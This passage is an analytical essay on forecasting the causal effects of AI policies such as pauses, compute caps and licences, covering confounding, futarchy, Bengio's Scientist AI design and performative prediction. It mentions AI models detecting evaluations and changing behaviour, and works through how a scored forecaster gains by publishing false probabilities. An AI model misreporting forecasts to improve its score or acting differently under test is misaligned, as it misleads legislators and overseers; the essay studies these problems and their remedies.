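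In two of the models, Bai could recover much of the true effect from the internal representations even though the forecasts didn't reflect it. A few minutes of extra training on 3,000 synthetic series with interventions cut the error by up to 83%. These models are much narrower than Opus 5, which can at least write down that a shock is driving its answer, so the percentages probably don't apply to it. But the result suggests that a list of 1,024 branches won't help much if the forecaster fills it in with associations. The extra training is also harder to do for AI policy, because there is no collection of past national pauses to train on.

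Adjusting for a variable that the policy changes can hide the policy's effect. A cautious forecaster might adjust for whether a dangerous model exists by 2030, because that clearly matters to the risk. Suppose a pause works only by cutting the chance of such a model from 50% to 20%, and a disaster has a probability of 10% if the model exists and 1% if it doesn't. The pause then lowers the risk from 5.5% to 2.8%. But the pause changes neither the 10% nor the 1%, so a forecaster who adjusts for the model's existence will find no effect.

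Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, call such variables bad controls. They also show that restricting the list to things that happened before the decision isn't always enough. Attendance at AI safety conferences could rise because campaign groups have more money, which also makes a pause more likely, or because researchers have privately seen something alarming, which makes a disaster more likely. Among futures with the same high attendance, researchers are less likely to have seen something alarming if campaign groups have more money, because the money already helps explain the attendance. Adjusting for attendance would therefore make the pause look safer than it is, even if there was no bias to begin with.

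A longer list makes it less likely that a confounder is missing, but it also makes it harder to find comparable futures with and without the policy. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that if adopting and rejecting the policy each have a probability of at least 10% in every branch, no method can use the list to predict the choice with more than 90% accuracy. But a list of everything that influences a vote in Congress would make the vote very predictable, so in some branches one of the options would have almost no chance.

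For a pause, the problem exists even before anyone writes a list. If Opus 5's figure of 1.5% for a pause is right, always predicting "no pause" will be correct 98.5% of the time. In the toy model, whether the pause helps depends on the difference between 4% and 6% in the branch with a pause and no shock, which contains 285 of the 100,000 futures. Splitting those 285 futures among 1,024 combinations leaves most of the combinations empty.

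*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* distinguishes combinations that are missing from the data by chance from those that couldn't occur at all. A hostile president and Congress passing a pause for no particular reason is close to the second kind. A forecaster can still estimate the risk in that case by reasoning about how a pause affects companies, chips and foreign competitors. D'Amour and colleagues allow for a similar approach, in which an analyst makes assumptions about how the outcome arises and so needs less overlap. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on those assumptions.

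The main weakness of the proposal for AI policy is probably that it replaces one hard judgement about how a pause works with thousands of smaller ones by the same forecaster. If an AI overestimates how much research would move abroad, it is likely to do so in every branch, and the errors won't cancel. Checking the branches for consistency wouldn't expose the mistake. Opus 5's original figures are already consistent: 1.5% of 62% plus 98.5% of 8% is an overall risk of 8.8%.

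### Asking for advice instead

For what it calls a decision forecast, FutureSearch tells its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision maker, who will decide soon and will be influenced by the forecast. The forecaster treats each option as a separate hypothetical and counts everything that follows from the decision, including how other people change their behaviour in response. FutureSearch's own solution uses no diagram or list of variables.

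FutureSearch's technical documentation, *Decision*, describes the forecaster as reasoning through mechanism and "never through what your choice would reveal about the world". The user can replace the default assumptions, for example by specifying that a grant is public and that no other funder will step in. A legislator could likewise specify whether China joins a pause, or leave the forecaster to estimate it.

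The adviser framing is reasonable because it leaves little time for a shock between the forecast and the decision. FutureSearch reports that people give causal advice in conversation without drawing diagrams, and that its forecaster appears to do this as well as a great human forecaster. The company bases that judgement on reading the AI's reasoning. Its published track record is for ordinary forecasts, and good scores on those don't show that the causal forecasts are right.

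FutureSearch says that decision forecasts depend on four assumptions. It designed the forecasts for uses such as grantmaking, where a single funder has read the application and makes a payment it can't easily take back. A legislature fits that description much less well.

*Someone specific is deciding.* FutureSearch's example of a failure is a committee, because the forecaster starts to think about what would persuade its members. An act of Congress raises the same problem, since it depends on many members and a president who can veto it. One member's vote is a decision by a specific person, but it usually doesn't change the outcome. The forecaster could instead assume that the vote is tied and this member breaks the tie. Dynomight describes a similar proposal by Hanson for election markets that count only when the result is very close. This assumption removes some of the confounding, but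 it makes the forecast about an unusual law. A pause that passed by one vote might face more lawsuits and a quicker repeal than one that passed easily.

*The decider supplies the context.* A legislature can do this fairly well, because it can give the predictor the bill, the amendments and the testimony. It can't supply rules that officials haven't written yet, and it may be unwilling to share classified briefings. Members may also have reasons for their votes that they'd rather not explain.

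*The decision is soon.* This is true on the day of the final vote, but not while a committee is still choosing between a cap and a licence, which is when a forecast could most improve the bill. A forecaster asked at that point has to consider everything that might happen before the vote, including shocks.

*The decision is hard to undo.* Reviving a rejected bill is easier than repealing a law. FutureSearch gives this case as a failure because legislation that doesn't pass this month may pass next month. If Congress adopts a pause a year later in half the futures where it first rejects one, the forecast for "no" is partly a forecast for a delayed pause, and the difference between the two options will look smaller than the effect of pausing compared with never pausing. The legislator may want that smaller difference, since it is the effect of the vote, but the question has to specify which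 one.

A final vote on a finished bill comes closest to meeting all four. Opus 5's question was about any pause before the end of the year, with no particular decision-maker. FutureSearch acknowledges at the end of its post that it didn't fix that example.

### Dynomight and Hanson on decision markets

Prediction market designers have argued about the same problem for years. In a conditional market, traders bet on an outcome under a policy and get their money back if nobody adopts the policy. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use the prices from such markets to make decisions, an idea he later called futarchy.

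Dynomight objected in 2022 that these prices are conditional probabilities, with all the problems of observational data. Traders might expect higher carbon emissions in futures with a climate treaty because rising emissions frighten voters into demanding one. In a real market with play money, the chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 stood at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thought most of the gap was probably causal, but a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had believed.

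Hanson's usual answer is to let the market make the decision, so that nothing else can influence it. Dynomight replied in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) with an example about two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). Traders bet on each coin landing heads, and the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds the bets on the other.

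Coin A is the better choice, but suppose somebody will reveal the truth about coin B before the market closes. A trader who buys a contract on B for 90 cents can hardly lose. If B always lands heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it and the contract pays a dollar. If B always lands tails, its price collapses and the trader gets the 90 cents back. Traders will therefore bid the price of B far above that of A before the truth is revealed, although everyone agrees that A is more likely to land heads. Hanson reports in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that traders did this when somebody ran the experiment. By the time the market closed, after the truth about B had been revealed, the prices did reflect causal effects.

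Hanson accepts that the early prices are badly biased, but replies that the bias arises only if new information arrives after traders set the price and somebody then uses that information to decide. He would avoid it by announcing the time of the decision just beforehand and letting people who know what the decision makers know trade in the market. If the right time to decide is uncertain, the market could offer "wait" as a third option at each step. In an earlier post, *Decision Selection Bias*, he says more generally that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision is based on different information from the prices.

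The toy model shows why this sometimes works. Once a forecaster knows that there hasn't been a shock, the conditional forecasts are 4% with a pause and 5% without. These are also the causal forecasts, because the shock is the only confounder. So Hanson is right about a forecast made just before a vote by someone who knows everything relevant that the voters know, while Dynomight is right about one made months ahead, or by someone who knows less than the voters. Opus 5's question left weeks in which a shock could occur, so Dynomight is right about that question too.

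A later essay, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that Hanson's remedy fails even when the market makes the decision. Each trader knows something the others don't, so the market's choice gives them all new information. If the market approves a bailout, traders infer that others expect a crisis, and they lower their forecasts for the bailout even if it would help. Forecasts for a pause could fall for the same reason, if traders took its approval as a sign that insiders are frightened. But the argument depends on traders having different information. A single predictor that already had everything the legislators had would learn nothing from their vote, so the objection is weaker against an AI adviser than against a market.

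Both sides agree that deciding at random can break the link between the policy and its background. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die and, if it lands on 20, deciding by coin flip. Bets must count only when the coin decides. If they counted after every decision, the toy model's forecasts would still be 27% with the pause and 8% without. Hanson prefers to reject a random 5% of the changes an organisation was about to adopt, because that is less risky than adopting changes at random. He says this may still bias the forecast for adoption, which is the forecast that went wrong for the pause. It also seems very unlikely that Congress would pass a pause and then let a dice roll cancel it.

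Sharing information with the forecaster is then the practical remedy for a legislature, but secrecy limits it. Suppose senators hear in a classified briefing that an AI agent nearly caused a disaster, and then vote on a pause. A forecaster who has the same briefing can tell them how the pause would affect the risk. But a forecaster who has only public sources will treat a yes vote as a sign that the senators heard something alarming, and so will forecast a higher risk of disaster if the pause passes.

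## What the Scientist AI design can answer about a policy

A forecaster who knows everything the senators know still has to work out what a pause would do. Bengio and colleagues want LawZero's planned Predictor to approximate a probability distribution over causal models, which suits this kind of question because anyone with a causal model can calculate the effects of imposing a policy. But their 2026 paper is mainly about safety, and the causal questions it requires the Predictor to answer are narrower than those a legislator would ask.

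### Turning testimony into evidence

After contextualisation, little of the evidence about AI regulation would count as fact. Even Kaplan's figures for the computation behind Claude models would enter the training data only as Anthropic's claims. The same goes for theories. However many researchers believe that more computation produces more capable models, the Predictor would have to treat this as a hypothesis. (LawZero's plain-language account is looser and lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements.)

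Bengio and colleagues add a rule that stops the system from learning only who said what. Whenever the data contain a claim, the system must consider the claim's truth as one possible reason somebody made it. Suppose a trade association tells a committee that licensing would halve investment in start-ups. The system treats the truth of that claim as a latent variable, something nobody has observed and whose probability it must infer. Another possible reason for the testimony is that the association wants to avoid licence fees.

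In a made-up example, the Predictor initially gives the claim a 30% chance of being true. The association would testify this way 95% of the time if the claim were true and 90% if it were false, so its testimony raises the probability only to 31%. An independent auditor would report the same thing 60% of the time if the claim were true and 10% if it were false, so the auditor's report alone would raise the probability from 30% to 72%.

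The Predictor therefore has to estimate how reliable each source is. For a weather service, it could compare old forecasts with measured rainfall. Few claims about the effects of AI licensing have been tested yet, so the Predictor would have to rely on the association's record on other kinds of regulation, if there is one.

Bengio and colleagues assume that facts about the world will usually explain the data better than facts about what people say, since people's beliefs generally have causes in the world. This is plausible for beliefs about the shape of the Earth, but less convincing for beliefs about a pause on AI, because no such pause has happened that could have caused them. Experts may agree about pauses because they understand how AI companies work, or because they have all read the same few essays.

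### A causal model written as a program

In this design, a causal model gives each variable a set of direct causes, some random noise and a rule for computing its value from them. The Predictor would deal with far too many variables for anyone to list the rules, so Bengio and colleagues treat each model as a computer program that produces the rule for any variable on request. The earlier toy model of shocks and pauses needs only three rules, which determine whether a shock happens, whether Congress passes a pause and whether a disaster follows. The causal forecast for imposing a pause comes from replacing the second rule with "Congress passes a pause", leaving the other two alone and running the program many times.

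Nobody knows which program is right, so the Predictor has to spread its belief over many of them. The prior favours short programs, and the data then shift weight towards the programs that explain them best. The forecast for a policy is the average of what the programs predict, using those weights:

P(y | do(a), D) = Σ P(W | D) P(y | W, do(a)), summed over causal models W

Here a is the policy, y is the outcome and D is the training data. Programs that describe the same model count as one. The weights P(W | D) are the same for every policy, since imposing a cap doesn't change how AI progress works or reveal anything about it.

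### A toy forecast for a compute cap

Suppose only two causal models are left, and they differ on what has been driving AI progress. The outcome being forecast is that some developer builds an AI with a particular dangerous capability by 2032. All the numbers are invented.

| Causal model | Weight | Chance without the cap | Chance with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training computation drives progress | 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
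| 2. Better algorithms drive progress | 0.6 | 60% | 55% |
| Weighted average | | 60% | 41% |

The forecast with the cap is:

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 55% = 41%

A conditional forecast could differ even with the same two models, because news that Congress had passed the cap might be evidence that computation drives progress.

The fall from 60% to 41% combines a 40% chance that the cap cuts the danger by two thirds with a 60% chance that it does almost nothing. A legislator who sees only the overall fall would probably conclude that the cap is a dependable, moderately useful measure, which neither model supports. Knowing both possibilities, the legislator might pay for research into which model is right before voting, or look for a second measure that would work if algorithms are what matters.

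An error range around the average wouldn't reveal the disagreement. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor can support statements about ranges once somebody has bounded its calculation error. If that error is at most 5 percentage points, an output of 41% means the exact average is between 36% and 46%. Both 20% and 55% are outside this range because it reflects only how accurately the system computed the average.

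An earlier safety result by Bengio and other collaborators used the most cautious plausible theory instead of an average. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on that result, explains that the guardrail would reject an action if the probability of harm under that theory exceeded a limit. For the cap, the most cautious theory is model 2, which gives 55%. This caution suits a guardrail because the 2026 paper assumes that withholding an answer is the safe default. A legislature has no such default, since rejecting the cap leaves the probability of harm at 60% in both models. The worst case for passing the bill therefore has to be compared with the worst case for rejecting it.

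### Choosing which explanations to consider

A real system couldn't add up every possible program. Bengio and colleagues therefore plan a second trained component, the Explainer, which generates small sets of intermediate statements relevant to the question. For the cap, one set might include "companies below the cap will double their spending on algorithms" and "a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 will match one trained with 10^27 in 2027". The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system averages over several sets to get its answer.

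The system can return these statements along with the number, which might let a committee see the two components. A member who thought the second statement far-fetched could ask what the forecast would be without it.

Fornasiere and colleagues, who call this component the generator, don't require it to be neutral. It may produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the Predictor judges them fairly. That helps against bad arguments but not against missing ones. Suppose the Explainer never proposes that a cap could push research to a secretive developer abroad. If that model deserved a weight of 25% and gave a 70% chance of the dangerous capability, the forecast should have been:

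0.75 × 41% + 0.25 × 70% = 48%

No one could tell from the original 41% that anything was missing. A legislature could reduce this problem by letting opponents of a bill submit their own explanations for the Predictor to evaluate. The paper doesn't propose this, but it would fit the design, since the Predictor doesn't have to trust whoever suggests an explanation.

### The causal questions the paper requires

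*Beyond AGI How Scientist AI Models Could Prevent Catastrophic AI Risks*, a United Nations University commentary on the 2025 proposal, describes models that learn to predict the results of hypothetical interventions, such as how mask mandates would change infection rates. The formal requirement in the 2026 paper (Requirement 3.28) is much narrower. Developers must train the Predictor to answer questions about what would happen if the system itself released a particular answer, such as how likely a bank run would be if the system announced that one was 30% likely.

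Bengio and colleagues need causal forecasts for the guardrail, which compares the risk of harm if the system releases an answer with the risk if it withholds the answer. They describe the guardrail as covering harms from candidate actions more generally, so laws are a natural extension. A legislator wants the same kind of comparison between passing a bill and not passing it. But Bengio and colleagues don't mention laws in the requirement, and a Predictor could meet it while being poor at predicting the effects of a cap.

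The system's own answers are also an easier case than laws. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a paper on predictions that affect their own outcomes, points out that conditioning and intervening give the same result if the predictor is given a hypothetical answer from outside. The results differ when the predictor also models the process that produced the answer. With a law, they differ from the start, because Congress is part of the world that the Predictor models and has reasons for what it passes.

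The mathematics is unfinished even for the system's own answers. According to Remark 3.30, do-statements, which represent interventions, aren't part of the formal language in which the paper defines its probabilities. The remark sketches a way to treat an intervention as conditioning on a variable that records how an outcome would respond, but leaves the details to later work. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating questions about interventions accurately an open problem.

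Extending the design to laws would require adding the act of imposing a law to the formal language. Every causal model would then need a rule for how the law comes about, so that the calculation can remove that rule. The definition of the act would also have to specify what comes with the law, because a cap with 500 inspectors is a different intervention from a cap with five, even if the text of the law is identical.

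The Predictor would need practice on policy questions with known answers. To train it on questions about its own answers, Bengio and colleagues suggest generating examples from small causal models and setting up artificial situations in which a prediction affects the outcome. Developers could create similar examples for policy questions from simulated policies and records of real trials. Bai's time-series forecasters improved a lot after a few minutes of similar training, but their task was far simpler than predicting what Congress or an AI company will do.

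One of the paper's rules suggests a test that doesn't require waiting years for an outcome. Under this rule, a do-statement may change the Predictor's probabilities for future events but not for past ones. A tester could ask how likely it is that a serious AI incident happened last month, then ask again while specifying do(Congress passes a pause next week). The two answers should be the same. If the second is higher, the system is treating the imposed pause as evidence that an incident happened. A reader would make the same mistake by taking Opus 5's 62% as the effect of a pause. Failing this test would make a system unfit to advise on pauses, though a system could pass and still be wrong about their effects.

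### Data that fit two models equally well

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a system trained this way can't learn causes. It argues that no amount of data can reveal the right causal model without causal assumptions or the ability to act, and Scientist AI's training deliberately excludes acting in the world.

The objection rests on a general result in causal inference, which a small example can show. Suppose the data cover 100 AI research projects. Of the 50 that used a lot of computation, 40 produced a big advance. Of the 50 that used little, 10 did. Here are two explanations:

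- **Computation causes advances.** A project has an 80% chance of a big advance with a lot of computation and a 20% chance with a little.
- **Good ideas cause advances.** Fifty of the projects had a good idea and all of those succeeded, whatever computation they used. Funders gave a lot of computation to 40 of the projects with good ideas and to 10 of the others.

Both explanations fit the data perfectly, but they lead to different predictions about a cap that limits every project to a little computation. The first predicts that 20 of the 100 projects would produce a big advance under the cap, and the second predicts 50. Data on a million more projects chosen in the same way wouldn't help determine which explanation is right.

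A Bayesian system therefore keeps the relative weights that its prior gave the two explanations. The prior in Bengio and colleagues' design favours short programs. If each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, making model 1 in the compute-cap example one bit shorter would raise its weight from 40% to 57% and lower the forecast from 41% to 35%. Details like this shouldn't matter to a legislator, but they would affect the answer where the data can't distinguish between the explanations.

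The paper gives an example of the same problem, in which its framework can't distinguish a model where an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds from one where the pounds determine the kilograms. The ambiguity is harmless in that example because the two measurements can't change separately, but a law can restrict either computation or ideas and leave the other alone.

A commenter on the LessWrong post replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before their effects and that people are usually right when they use causal language. The Predictor would have the first assumption built in, because Bengio and colleagues exclude models in which a cause comes later than its effect. This assumption doesn't help with the research projects, since the good idea comes before both the computation and the advance. The second assumption works well for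 smoking and lung cancer but less well for AI policy, where experts make contradictory causal claims.

An experiment would help more. Suppose somebody picks ten projects by lottery, so that the choice doesn't depend on how good their ideas are, and gives them only a little computation. The first explanation predicts about two big advances and the second about five. If there are two, the weight of the first explanation rises from 40% to 82%.

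The Predictor can learn from the record of a lottery without running one itself, and Bengio and colleagues expect the training data to include medical studies and replicated experiments. So the critic is right that data on what people happened to do can't settle causal questions without further assumptions, but wrong to conclude that the AI itself must act, because someone else may already have run the experiment. In the comments, the critic objects that a system which pulls together causes other people have found is a "knowledge indexing AI" and not a scientist, but such a system might still give a legislator what they need.

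There are few AI policy experiments to index, and countries won't be randomly assigned to pause AI development. An AI company could assign chips to its research teams by lottery, which would give useful evidence about one step in forecasting a cap's effects. The result wouldn't show whether companies would evade the cap or whether other countries would copy it.

Bengio and colleagues require the data to be informative, but only in the sense that, as the dataset grows, it must come to contain as much information about the right causal model as all the facts that anybody could observe. If those facts can't separate two models, a dataset can meet the requirement and still not show which one is right. The observable facts don't include what would have happened if a policy decision had gone the other way.

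### Which parts of a pause or a licence have happened before

The design also assumes that every future event follows a causal rule that governed some past event (Requirement 3.32). Bengio and colleagues give the laws of physics as an example. Even a worldwide pause on AI development meets the requirement in that sense, because the laws of physics would still hold. But physics is no practical help in predicting a treaty negotiation, so a policy forecast needs rules about companies and governments, which are less likely to hold in new conditions.

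A pause or a licence is a series of steps, and some of them have better precedents than others.

| Step | Nearest past case | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Pause: countries check on each other | Inspections under nuclear arms treaties | Training runs may be easier to hide than missiles |
| Pause: researchers use the time to improve safety | Biologists' voluntary halt to some recombinant-DNA experiments in 1974 | The safety methods have to work on models that nobody has built |
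| Pause: companies restart afterwards | Industries reopening after a shutdown | Companies may have spent the pause collecting chips and better algorithms |
| Licence: officials test and approve a product | Approval of medicines and aircraft | The product may recognise the test and behave differently |
| Licence: users avoid the rules | Illegal copying of software | The software may help its users to avoid detection |

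Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some AI models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. A new medicine can't do that, so a licensing test for AI may be less reliable than experience with medicines suggests. Predicting how an agent will respond to a change in its circumstances also has mathematical limits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves a necessary condition for an AI's decision after an intervention to be even "weakly predictable".

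A forecast can be uncertain even when the rule that determines the outcome stays the same. Suppose that whether Chinese developers speed up their work depends on whether the United States has paused and whether China has. History contains only one of the four combinations, the one in which neither country has paused. Even if the rule is exactly the same in 2030 as it is now, the Predictor would have to infer what happens in the other three from its prior and from other cases of rivalry between countries.

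The effects of an agent licence are probably easier to forecast than those of a global pause. Governments have run many licensing systems, and they could introduce this one for some kinds of agent before others, which would produce data for later forecasts. A global pause would leave no country outside it for comparison. A forecaster could learn from partial pauses, but much of the argument for a global pause is that it would remove the competition that makes partial ones fail.

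### How far the accuracy argument goes

Bengio and colleagues' case for accuracy is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as data and computation grow without limit. They don't work out how large the errors would be for any particular amount of data and computation. They also assume that training brings the Predictor close to the Bayesian posterior on most of the questions users ask. Confident mistakes then become rare, but they can still occur on unusual questions. The paper compares such mistakes to the failure of established scientific theories when experiments reached conditions nobody had tested before. Forecasts about a global pause could fail in the same way, because nobody has tested one.

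The posterior itself may be wrong about the dangers. Whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards is, in the paper's words, "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". If a pause would prevent a kind of disaster that the data contain no sign of, the forecasts with and without the pause will both omit it, so the difference between them will understate what the pause achieves.

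The algorithm for contextualisation is unfinished, which matters especially for licensing. Suppose companies report half as many incidents after a licensing law takes effect. If the algorithm labels the reports as measurements, the Predictor will learn that incidents halved. If it labels them as claims, the Predictor can allow for the possibility that companies are hiding incidents to keep their licences. Bengio and colleagues want doubtful cases labelled as claims, which is the right choice here, but somebody still has to build a system that does this reliably for millions of documents.

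*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises a deeper objection to the earlier safety result. The proof works only if the true theory is among those the system considers, and otherwise it doesn't provide even a weaker guarantee. Checking this condition would mean checking that the system's picture of the world is good enough, which the guarantee was supposed to establish. The 2026 paper keeps a similar assumption. It argues that a program of unlimited length can express any known scientific model, so the range of possible models is wide enough to include a correct one.

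That reasonably answers the worry that the class contains no correct model. It helps a legislator less, because a legislator needs the system to find a good model with the computation available. A correct program for how governments and AI companies would react to a global pause might be extremely long, and the prior gives longer programs lower probability. The Explainer would have to propose a simpler model that was still accurate enough, and the paper gives no way to tell in advance whether it would.

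According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, critics also doubt that the approach will be as technically solid in practice and fear that it will arrive too late to matter. Delay would be a particular problem for legislation, since Congress may vote on caps and licences before a full Predictor exists. A fine-tuned version of an existing model could be ready sooner, though without the safety guarantee. Researchers could give it the test about past incidents straight away, and could check whether it recovers the known effects of policies in simulations it hasn't seen.

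## When the forecast changes the decision it is about

Suppose a Predictor passes those tests and Congress starts to rely on it. Its forecasts of AI risk would then affect the risk, because Congress could pass a law after an alarming forecast or reject it after a reassuring one. Researchers call it performative prediction when publishing a prediction changes the predicted outcome. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists this among the basic problems with AI systems that only answer questions.

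A forecast can make itself false by changing what a legislature decides, and a forecaster rewarded for accuracy can score better by persuading legislators to choose whichever option is easier to predict.

### A number that makes itself false

Suppose Congress will pass a compute cap if the published risk of a disaster is at least 10%, and will otherwise do nothing. The true risk is 15% without the cap and 4% with it. If the Predictor publishes 10% or more, Congress passes the cap and the risk falls to 4%, but if it publishes anything lower, the risk stays at 15%, so no published number can be right.

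Bengio and colleagues give the condition that a published forecast should satisfy:

q = Q(y | x, do(published answer = q))

Here y is the outcome, x is the context of the question and q is the published number. The right-hand side is the Predictor's estimate when it accounts for people having read q. A number that satisfies the condition is a fixed point, meaning that the Predictor would still give the same estimate after publication. According to the paper, a question may have several fixed points or none.

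If no number satisfies the condition, Bengio and colleagues would let the Scaffold, the ordinary software around the Predictor that decides what to release, publish one that comes close. In the case of the cap, publishing 9.9% leads to a risk of 15%, a gap of 5.1 points, while publishing 10% leads to a risk of 4%, a gap of 6 points. If the Scaffold picked the smallest gap, it would publish a number just under 10%. Congress would then reject the cap, and the risk would stay at 15%.

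Real legislatures don't have such a sharp threshold. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that a fixed point always exists if the true probability changes smoothly with the published one. Suppose the cap's chance of passing rises steadily from zero when the published risk is 5% to certainty when it is 15%. A forecast of about 9.8% is then stable, because it gives the cap a 47.6% chance of passing:

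0.476 × 4% + 0.524 × 15% = 9.8%

This forecast is correct, but it's no help to a legislator. It averages the risk with the cap and the risk without it, weighted by a guess about how the legislator and their colleagues will vote.

### Publishing a pair

The Predictor could instead publish "15% without the cap, 4% with it". Legislators who read this pass the cap, so 4% is the correct figure. The forecast would also have been correct if they had rejected the cap for some other reason, because it gives 15% for that case.

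*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses Covid as its example. A forecast of many infections can lead officials to impose social distancing, which prevents the infections. Separate forecasts with and without distancing avoid this problem. Climate scientists already publish such forecasts when they project temperatures under several air pollution scenarios.

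The pair has this advantage only if publication affects the outcome solely through the choice between the options. Boeken and colleagues prove that if all we know is which variables can influence which, this condition is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct set of forecasts exists. (They also assume that there is no confounder behind the choice and the outcome.)

Developers could easily break the condition. Suppose Congress will pass the cap if the published pair shows it cutting the risk by at least 5 points, and the cap starts six months after the vote. Developers who read "15% without, 4% with" expect a cap, so they rush to finish their largest training runs before it starts. This raises the risk with the cap to 12%. The risk without it is still 15%, since they would have trained those models anyway. If the Predictor publishes "15% without, 12% with", nobody expects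 a cap or rushes, so a cap that passed unexpectedly would bring the risk down to 4%, and no pair in this example is stable.

Publishing the forecast could also lead a company that reads "4% with the cap" to spend less on its own safeguards, or a foreign government that reads "15% without" to start hardening its infrastructure.

One repair is to add the developers' reaction to the condition:

| | Developers rush | Developers don't rush |
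|---|---|---|
| Cap | 12% | 4% |
| No cap | 15% | 15% |

These four numbers stay true after publication if it has no other effects. But the legislator now has to know which column will apply, and that depends on what the Predictor publishes. Congress could remove this dependence by making the cap also cover training runs that developers start before the vote. Developers would then gain nothing by rushing, and the pair "15% without, 4% with" would be stable again.

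Boeken and colleagues mention that some Covid forecasters avoided the problem by forecasting only a short way ahead, before new policies could have much effect. Someone who wants to know the risk in 2032 can't do this.

### Scoring only the option that Congress chooses

Even when a correct pair of forecasts exists, a forecaster may have a reason not to report it. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 20% with a pause and 95% without one, and the legislature picks the option with the lower published risk. It can then score the forecaster only on that option, because the other never happens.

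| | Honest forecaster | Dishonest forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Published risk with the pause | 20% | 99% |
| Published risk without it | 95% | 95% |
| What the legislature does | Pauses | Doesn't pause |
| Expected Brier score | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 |

Lower scores are better, so the dishonest forecaster does more than three times as well by making a disaster almost certain. Its forecast for the option the legislature chose is perfectly accurate, and nobody tests the false 99%. It scores better because a forecaster who states the true probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is worst at 50% and improves as p approaches 0% or 100%.

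The incentive can sometimes favour safety rather than disaster. When the risk is below 50% with or without a law, the safer option is easier to predict, so a forecaster scored this way will tend to oversell safety laws. Suppose a very expensive cap would cut the risk only from 10% to 9.5%. An honest forecast leads Congress to reject it, and the forecaster's expected score is 0.09. If the forecaster claims that the risk without the cap is 30%, Congress adopts it and the expected score improves to 0.086.

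*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, credits Othman and Sandholm with being the first to formalise this problem, in 2010. They studied a decision maker who always picks the option with the best forecast. With one expert, a suitable scoring rule can get the expert to reveal which option the decision maker would prefer. But Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule makes honesty each expert's best choice in a decision market, where many experts revise a shared forecast in turn.

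The remedy that Chen and colleagues found is to give every option some chance of being chosen, then divide each score by the chance that its option had. Suppose the legislature follows the forecast 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time. The honest forecaster's expected score is then:

0.9 × (0.16 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.0475 / 0.1) = 0.2075

The dishonest forecaster is now penalised for its false 99% whenever the legislature pauses anyway, and its expected score is 0.83. Randomising isn't enough without the division, because under ordinary Brier scores the dishonest forecaster would still win, with an expected score of 0.12 against the honest forecaster's 0.15.

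Chen and colleagues also prove that every option must have some chance of being chosen. If an option could never be chosen, two experts who disagreed only about that option would always face the same outcomes, so no score could make honesty the uniquely best choice for both.

The remedy would be dangerous here, because rejecting the pause 10% of the time raises the overall risk from 20% to 27.5%. The legislature could reduce the rejection rate to one in a thousand votes, but it would then have to multiply the score by a thousand when it did reject the pause. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the same trade-off between choosing bad options and facing huge, erratic payments. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) considers randomisation an obstacle even for loans and construction projects, where much less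 is at stake than in a national pause.

Officials could randomise smaller decisions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) suggests funding the research project that an AI recommends along with another drawn at random, and rewarding the AI for how much better its choice does. A licensing office could do something similar with inspections. Good results would be some evidence of a forecaster's skill, though a forecaster that predicts inspections well can still be bad at predicting pauses.

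Other remedies avoid randomising but have their own drawbacks. One is to reward the forecaster for how well things turn out. Boeken and colleagues show that, if publishing the forecast affects the outcome only by influencing the decision, such a forecaster has no reason to push the decision maker towards a worse option. But a forecaster rewarded for preventing disasters has a stake in the outcome, which Scientist AI is supposed to avoid, and legislators would have to agree on what counts as a good outcome. Another remedy is to estimate how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities, but this requires at least two observations of each option. Forecasters can also be made to compete with each other, or be rewarded for predicting each other's answers (reciprocal scoring).

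### Training without a reward for what happens next

All of these schemes depend on somebody rewarding the forecaster according to what happens after publication. Consequence-invariance rules this out during the Predictor's training, which scores the answers for both options against past data. Calling the pause hopeless would therefore count as an error even if Congress never paused. Bengio and colleagues also rule out subtler rewards, such as releasing several versions of the Predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts came true.

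Oesterheld and colleagues give another reason to remove the reward. They show that a forecaster that maximises an ordinary accuracy score will usually misreport if its forecast affects the outcome, even when it publishes only one number and a stable forecast exists. Suppose the question is whether a large developer will evade an agent licence, and companies tend to copy what they expect their competitors to do. The stable forecast is 30%, and each point by which the published number falls below that lowers the true probability by half a point. Publishing 30% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21. Publishing 0% lowers the true probability to 15% and gives an expected score of 0.15. Lower Brier scores are better, so the forecaster does best by publishing 0%, even though the true probability is then 15%.

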